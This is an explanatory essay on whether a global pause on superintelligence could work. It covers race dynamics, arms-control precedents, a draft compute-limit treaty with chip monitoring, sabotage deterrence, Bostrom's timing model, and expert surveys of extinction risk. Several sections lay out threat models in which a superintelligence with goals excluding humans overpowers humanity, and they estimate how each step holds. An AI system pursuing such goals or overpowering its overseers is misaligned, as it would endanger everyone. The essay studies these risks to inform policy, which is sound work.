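| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

When every team's skill is known, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, because the runner-up would abandon all care to overtake it. More teams usually mean a smaller gap between first and second place. The percentages are this high because of an extreme assumption, that the teams put no value on a rival's safe success.

The result doesn't mean that secrecy would help a pause. In the model, the dangerous information is how close the race is, whereas countries that had agreed to stop would need to know whether anyone was racing at all.

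Rendall and colleagues describe a further problem with having many rivals, which is that the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects to build general AI, in 37 countries. If each had only a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging its system safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead is

1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 0.52

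Most of the 72 could never have afforded the computers to build a superintelligence, so the number that matters for a pause is much smaller. That number would grow if the necessary computers became cheap.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China has really begun. China's public behavior doesn't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The American government has even let Nvidia ship some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if officials believe there is a race.

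Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government that was racing might hide it. Chinese companies could also catch up without any national plan to win. But if American officials are wrong about China's aims, they could cause the race they fear, because China may feel forced to respond.

Others argue that the United States should race because superintelligence is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if America had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before America built superintelligence, that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Using up part of the lead would also let the rival catch up, so those who most fear the rival would be the least willing to slow down.

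### When countries have held back before

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Three years later both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons, but it did not require inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

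This is a bad precedent for trusting a promise that nobody can check. Still, the United States kept its restraint, and the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage by cheating. Nixon could stop partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might gain far more, and one successful violation could be enough to defeat a pause.

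The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. Neither side would give the assurance the other wanted.

Later efforts to limit nuclear weapons did better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. But the great powers agreed to these limits after they had built their weapons, and none has given them up. An agreement on superintelligence might be too late if it came after the first one was built.

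The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest success. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. When scientists found in 2018 that somebody was releasing a banned CFC again, they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. But nobody had to give up refrigerators, because substitutes existed. Specialised AI might partly replace superintelligence, for instance in designing drugs, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted to dominate its rivals.

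Scientists have also mostly refrained from editing genes that people would pass on to their children. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke this norm by editing human embryos, and in 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from them. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The restraint is impressive because the work can be done in a small laboratory with fairly cheap equipment. But there was little demand for the technique, since hardly any parents need it to have healthy children and no army wanted it.

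Countries and scientists can hold back from a technology even when some people badly want it. This has been easiest when they gave up little, and holding back from AI is much harder because of its expected profits and military uses.

### Can anyone hide a training run?

Some features of AI development make it easier to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it draws as much electricity as a city.

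Other features make control harder. A finished model is a very large file, so a thief can copy it. Researchers can work on better algorithms without a large building, and those algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Rendall and colleagues think that in the long run people will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, controls on chips could delay superintelligence but not prevent it forever.

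In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with controls intended to work while chips are still scarce. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. Members would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing AI systems.

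Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inside these facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

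A rough calculation shows how well the 16-chip limit might work. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years to reach the upper threshold. Sixty such groups could in theory do it together in a month, though coordinating them would slow them down and make them easier to find. The lower threshold is much easier to evade, because a single group could reach it in about 18 days.

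Better algorithms would weaken the thresholds. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would be as good as one 81 times larger today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan, since a few people can develop an idea with few chips. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, so anyone who still had access to existing systems might use them for the banned work.

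Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has other drawbacks. Humanity would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry would lose money. They also accept some risk that governments would abuse their enforcement powers, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

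An agreement between America and China alone would not be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest competitor to catch up within a couple of years. They think the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

### Stopping a rival by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a scheme that needs much less trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Because each country would expect this response, none would try to dominate the others.

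The scheme's main attraction is that it requires no signed agreement. But a threat prevents a race only if the rival believes it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction would start a war over it, especially against a country with nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack would do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues accept that governments might take the risk if there were clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself, just as America risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

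By then it might be too late, and the signs might be hard to read. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to measure how capable a model is. A country might attack a harmless project by mistake, or fail to notice a dangerous one. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

The treaty isn't entirely peaceful either, since Scher and colleagues list disrupting dangerous projects as one way to enforce it if other pressure fails. Its advantage is that inspectors could settle many doubts before anyone attacked, and countries would have agreed on the limits in advance.

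Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed where limits on AI fail. If all sides shared what they learned, whoever reached superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. That would make a race less dangerous without requiring anyone to stop, as long as the winner took the time to use the research.

### What governments and developers were doing by December 2026

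The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence showed that a ban had many supporters outside government. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. President Trump sees AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration opposes regulation partly because rules might help competitors.

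American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was an encouraging statement of a shared interest, but it did not limit AI development or provide for inspections.

The heads of several leading companies now say they want to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress in the most capable models. Amodei proposed three steps, which Cheng (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Companies would let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Sam Altman and Musk later endorsed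 the essay.

China's government criticised Amodei's plan to slow AI development. Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Another Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

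Their complaint has some merit. In an assurance game, a country that offers to stop while trying to weaken its rival gives that rival little reason to trust it. But anyone who expects China to refuse has a reason to restrict its access to chips, because the United States would then at least lose less by slowing down.

At the end of November, Anthropic took some steps of its own. It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and that period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and Amodei has asked Congress for rules that would bind other companies too (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model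 slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

A company in a fierce race, whose shares had started trading only that month, therefore chose on its own to slow down a little. This counts against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. But a six-week delay is short and doesn't show whether a company would give up its lead.

On 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should not pause unless China did too, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports. He thought the chance of China joining a global pause was "very low" but said "we should try". He considered a general slowdown more realistic. Democracies would use export controls to constrain China, and China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party's power. If Chinese leaders do fear losing control to AI, that fear may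 make a joint pause stable.

### How many people would die during a pause?

Even if countries could agree to a pause, people would still die during it, some from diseases that a friendly superintelligence might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a delay would be worth it for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

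He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

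People could also wait while researchers made AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, waiting is worth it as long as the yearly fall in risk saves more expected life than people lose by dying before the launch. The optimal moment comes when the risk has fallen to

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*k* + *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate, which he sets at 1/40, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, and *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of his results, with the value of *r* added in the last column.

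| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk low enough to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

Waits are short when research is fast, because the danger soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom finds that the wait of 8.1 months becomes 2.6 years for someone who values each future year 3 percent less than the one before. He also argues that researchers would learn fastest once they could study the finished system. He therefore favours a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

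One of his assumptions makes short pauses look much deadlier than they are. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people, or about 205 million, die every year. In reality, 62 million die, about 0.76 percent of the population, because most people's deaths are still decades away. Using that rate in the formula, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, lowers the acceptable risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk started at 20 percent, the best wait would be around ten years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise somewhat as today's population aged, but not nearly enough to restore the original answer.

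Häggström also raises moral objections in *Full speed ahead!* He complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want apart from long and pleasant lives. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. That objection would stand even if Bostrom's arithmetic were perfect, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the odds are good.

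A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would have happened if earlier generations had considered only the people then alive. If they had accepted a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 97 percent chance of extinction, their life expectancy would have risen, but we would probably not exist. Another reader defended the focus on living people, arguing that most of us care far more about our parents and children than about distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he endorses this focus only as one part of a more plausible moral view. He also wrote that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

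He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead dangerously when it ended. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it. He is less worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months, so such a pause would be short.

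Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers at least one or two extra years to work on safety. About 124 million people, or 1.5 percent of everyone alive, die in two years. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of them, a two-year pause that reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points would save more living people than it lost.

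## How likely do informed people think extinction is, and why do they disagree?

A pause can lower the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points only if the chance is at least 1.5 percent to begin with. Some well-informed people think it is far lower, and others put it above 90 percent. Their estimates differ partly because some are for extinction and others are for a broader kind of disaster.

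### Surveys and forecasting panels

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, and 38 percent of the researchers gave it at least 10 percent.

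Each researcher also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5 percent both with no time limit and for the next 100 years. In the third version, which specified that the disaster would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10 percent. This can't be more likely than the first version, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by making the danger easier to imagine.

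Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, so worried researchers might have been overrepresented. Grace's *FAQ* on the survey argues that this can't explain the result, because the invitation didn't mention risk, and researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists didn't swamp the survey, but people who have hardly thought about a subject may also be the most easily influenced by how a question is worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed a doomer's perspective.

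When a University College London survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This is consistent with the 5 percent median, since someone can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still mention misinformation first because it is already happening.

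Forecasting tournaments have fewer participants but require more work from each. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and 89 experts made and discussed forecasts from June to October. The superforecasters thought literal extinction much less likely than the AI experts did. About 42 percent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

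The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduce in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's newest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026, appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. Forecasters gave one estimate for slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for rapid progress, with AI by then matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

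| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because of AI | 5% (10% in the version about losing control) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% |
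| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| People at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment because of AI | 40–60% |

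The last two rows show how much the estimates depend on who attends. The summit was for leaders in the field of existential risk, and 59 of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers. One wrote that extinction itself had less than a 10 percent chance, but that permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the Harvard audience's average estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers on a similar question. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most.

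The 2026 panel's 10 percent is the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. Extinction would be less likely, and how much less depends on whether an AI that had killed a tenth of humanity would stop there. Levin thinks outcomes between that and extinction are rare, while Greenblatt's estimates give them a substantial probability.

In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median 70 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62 percent and the public 35 percent. So the low chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022 probably reflects how hard they think it is to kill everyone, or how slowly they expected AI to improve, more than a belief that AI is safe.

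### What individuals say

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over. The post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

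GDN Online reports that Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models low and didn't explain how he thought a future system would kill everyone. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) thought the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic. Both views can be right, since the experts were assessing existing systems and Hubinger's fear is about future ones.

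Lists of individual estimates often put very different predictions side by side. The figures below come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Scher and colleagues, and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Person | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undefined |
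| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks | 20% | AI turns out "catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | "Doom", undefined |
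| Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist | 99.9% | "Doom", undefined |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists Paul Christiano at 46 percent. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, not of the chance of extinction. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 percent, so his estimate for extinction in the same period could be no higher than that.

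### How moderate disagreements multiply

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between 0.01 and 95 percent. Much of the rest comes from multiplying probabilities. The usual argument that AI will cause extinction has four steps, so two people who disagree moderately about each step will disagree enormously about the result. The following probabilities are invented, and each is the chance that a step holds if the earlier ones do.

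| Link | A sceptic | A pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| People build a superintelligence this century | 50% | 90% |
| Its goals do not include human survival or welfare | 20% | 70% |
| It can overpower humanity | 30% | 85% |
| Nothing gives it a reason to leave humans alive | 20% | 70% |
| All four | 0.6% | 37% |

Neither person is extreme at any step. On the first link, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave an 80 percent chance of human-level AI before 2100, which lies between the two, though superintelligence is a higher bar. On the last, Greenblatt's estimate of about a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover is close to the sceptic's figure. The two people never differ by more than a factor of 3.5 at any one link. Yet their final figures differ by a factor of

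1.8 × 3.5 × 2.83 × 3.5 ≈ 62

This also helps explain why such people rarely persuade each other. If the pessimist wins the whole argument about goals and the sceptic raises that figure from 20 to 70 percent, the sceptic's total rises only from 0.6 to 2.1 percent. Even if the sceptic also fully concedes the last link, the total is about 7 percent, still far from 37. A single discovery would bring them to agree only if it changed their minds about several links at once.

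### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying many steps can make a risk look smaller than it is, because the steps may depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI is hard to control, and each of the last three links has an 80 percent chance of holding. In the other, it is easy to control, and each has a 20 percent chance. Someone who thinks about each link separately will say 50 percent every time and arrive at

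0.5³ = 0.125

The correct calculation works out each world separately and then averages them:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

So the careless method gives less than half the true risk. The remedy is to estimate each link assuming the earlier ones hold, as the table does, but people find this difficult. To estimate the third link properly, the sceptic has to imagine that developers have already built a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and then judge how good the safeguards in that world are likely to be. Dependence between links can also lower the risk. An AI strong enough to overpower us easily has less to fear from us, so it might have less reason to kill us.

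Another problem is that the four links describe only one route to extinction. A terrorist might use AI to design a disease, or AI systems might destroy our habitat while fighting each other. If there were five further routes, each with an independent 2 percent chance of killing everyone, together they would add

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

which is sixteen times the sceptic's original total. A sceptic can reply that 2 percent is far too high for most of these routes, given how hard RAND's researchers found it to describe a disaster that leaves no survivors. The routes also overlap, since most of them need AI that is very powerful and badly controlled. Still, anyone who has found a weak link in the usual argument has only dealt with that argument.

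The number of steps is partly a matter of choice, too. A pessimist can say that survival requires somebody to find a reliable alignment method, every leading developer to use it, the method to keep working as systems improve, and nobody to misuse the result. At 70 percent each, the chance of all four is 24 percent. Splitting either survival or extinction into required steps makes that outcome look unlikely. But a failure at one of these four steps wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so 24 percent is not the chance of survival.

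### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers have given long interviews. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unspoken ones. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

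Koçak and colleagues identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in the podcast. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from other guests, and where the conclusions contradicted each other, they looked for the premises that caused the disagreement. They then compared how often each type of premise caused disagreement with what they would expect if every type did so equally often.

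| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how it will develop. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and many good AI systems to help us recover from any failures. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks we would get no second chance.

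The most common arguments on each side also concern different links, so two people making them could argue without addressing each other's point. Ten optimistic guests doubted the first link, saying there was no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Twelve pessimistic guests described a superintelligence pursuing goals that had no place for humans, which is mostly about the second link.

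The finding that values matter little may not hold outside this group. Podcast guests who work in technology probably have more values in common than members of the public do, and including more guests like Richard Sutton, who asked whether being replaced by AI would be so bad, might have revealed sharper moral disagreement. The study also compares what people said in public, which isn't always what convinced them.

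A smaller experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute supports the main result, though. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Koçak and colleagues note that the discussions produced little convergence, and that here too the disagreement was mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals.

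Those estimates differ by a factor of about 167. Two groups would end up that far apart if they differed by a factor of only about 3.6 at each step of a four-step argument, so it is less surprising that several weeks of discussion among intelligent people failed to close the gap.

Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts. Some of it will arrive in time, such as evidence about whether AI keeps improving gradually and whether safety methods that work on one system still work on the next. It is harder to find out early whether a system that could kill us would hold back, because only a system with that ability can show this.

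### How far to trust the numbers

Extinction would happen at most once, so nobody can check whether a person who puts its probability at 10 percent is a better forecaster of it than one who says 1 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and Hadshar cautions that there is limited evidence that they are as accurate about AI or the distant future.

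AI researchers have made some large mistakes about their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, and it has since solved famous ones. Progress has been faster than they expected, which is a reason to raise the probability of the first link, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do with us.

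Their answers also depend on wording that should not matter. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. A forecaster who relied on the second question would conclude that human-level AI will probably not arrive this century, and would assign a lower probability to the first link.

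In a separate study, members of the public who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5 percent mean anything so low. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, and researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. This argument is persuasive for experts who say 10 percent or more, but less so for the many who say 1 or 2 percent.

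Even an honest estimate of 10 percent can be understood in two ways. Axios notes that inside an AI company it may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while most people hear it as they would a 10 percent chance of a plane crash, which would ground the aircraft. That uncertainty is still a reason for caution, because an airline that had no idea whether its new plane would crash wouldn't be allowed to carry passengers.

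The surveys are good evidence that some people who understand AI take extinction seriously, but they don't help much in choosing between a risk of 0.4 percent and one of 10 percent, and policy can depend on that choice. If the superforecasters' 2022 median is right, no pause could save enough living people to make up for two years of deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, but if Hubinger's estimate is right, a pause that removed a sixth of the risk would be enough.
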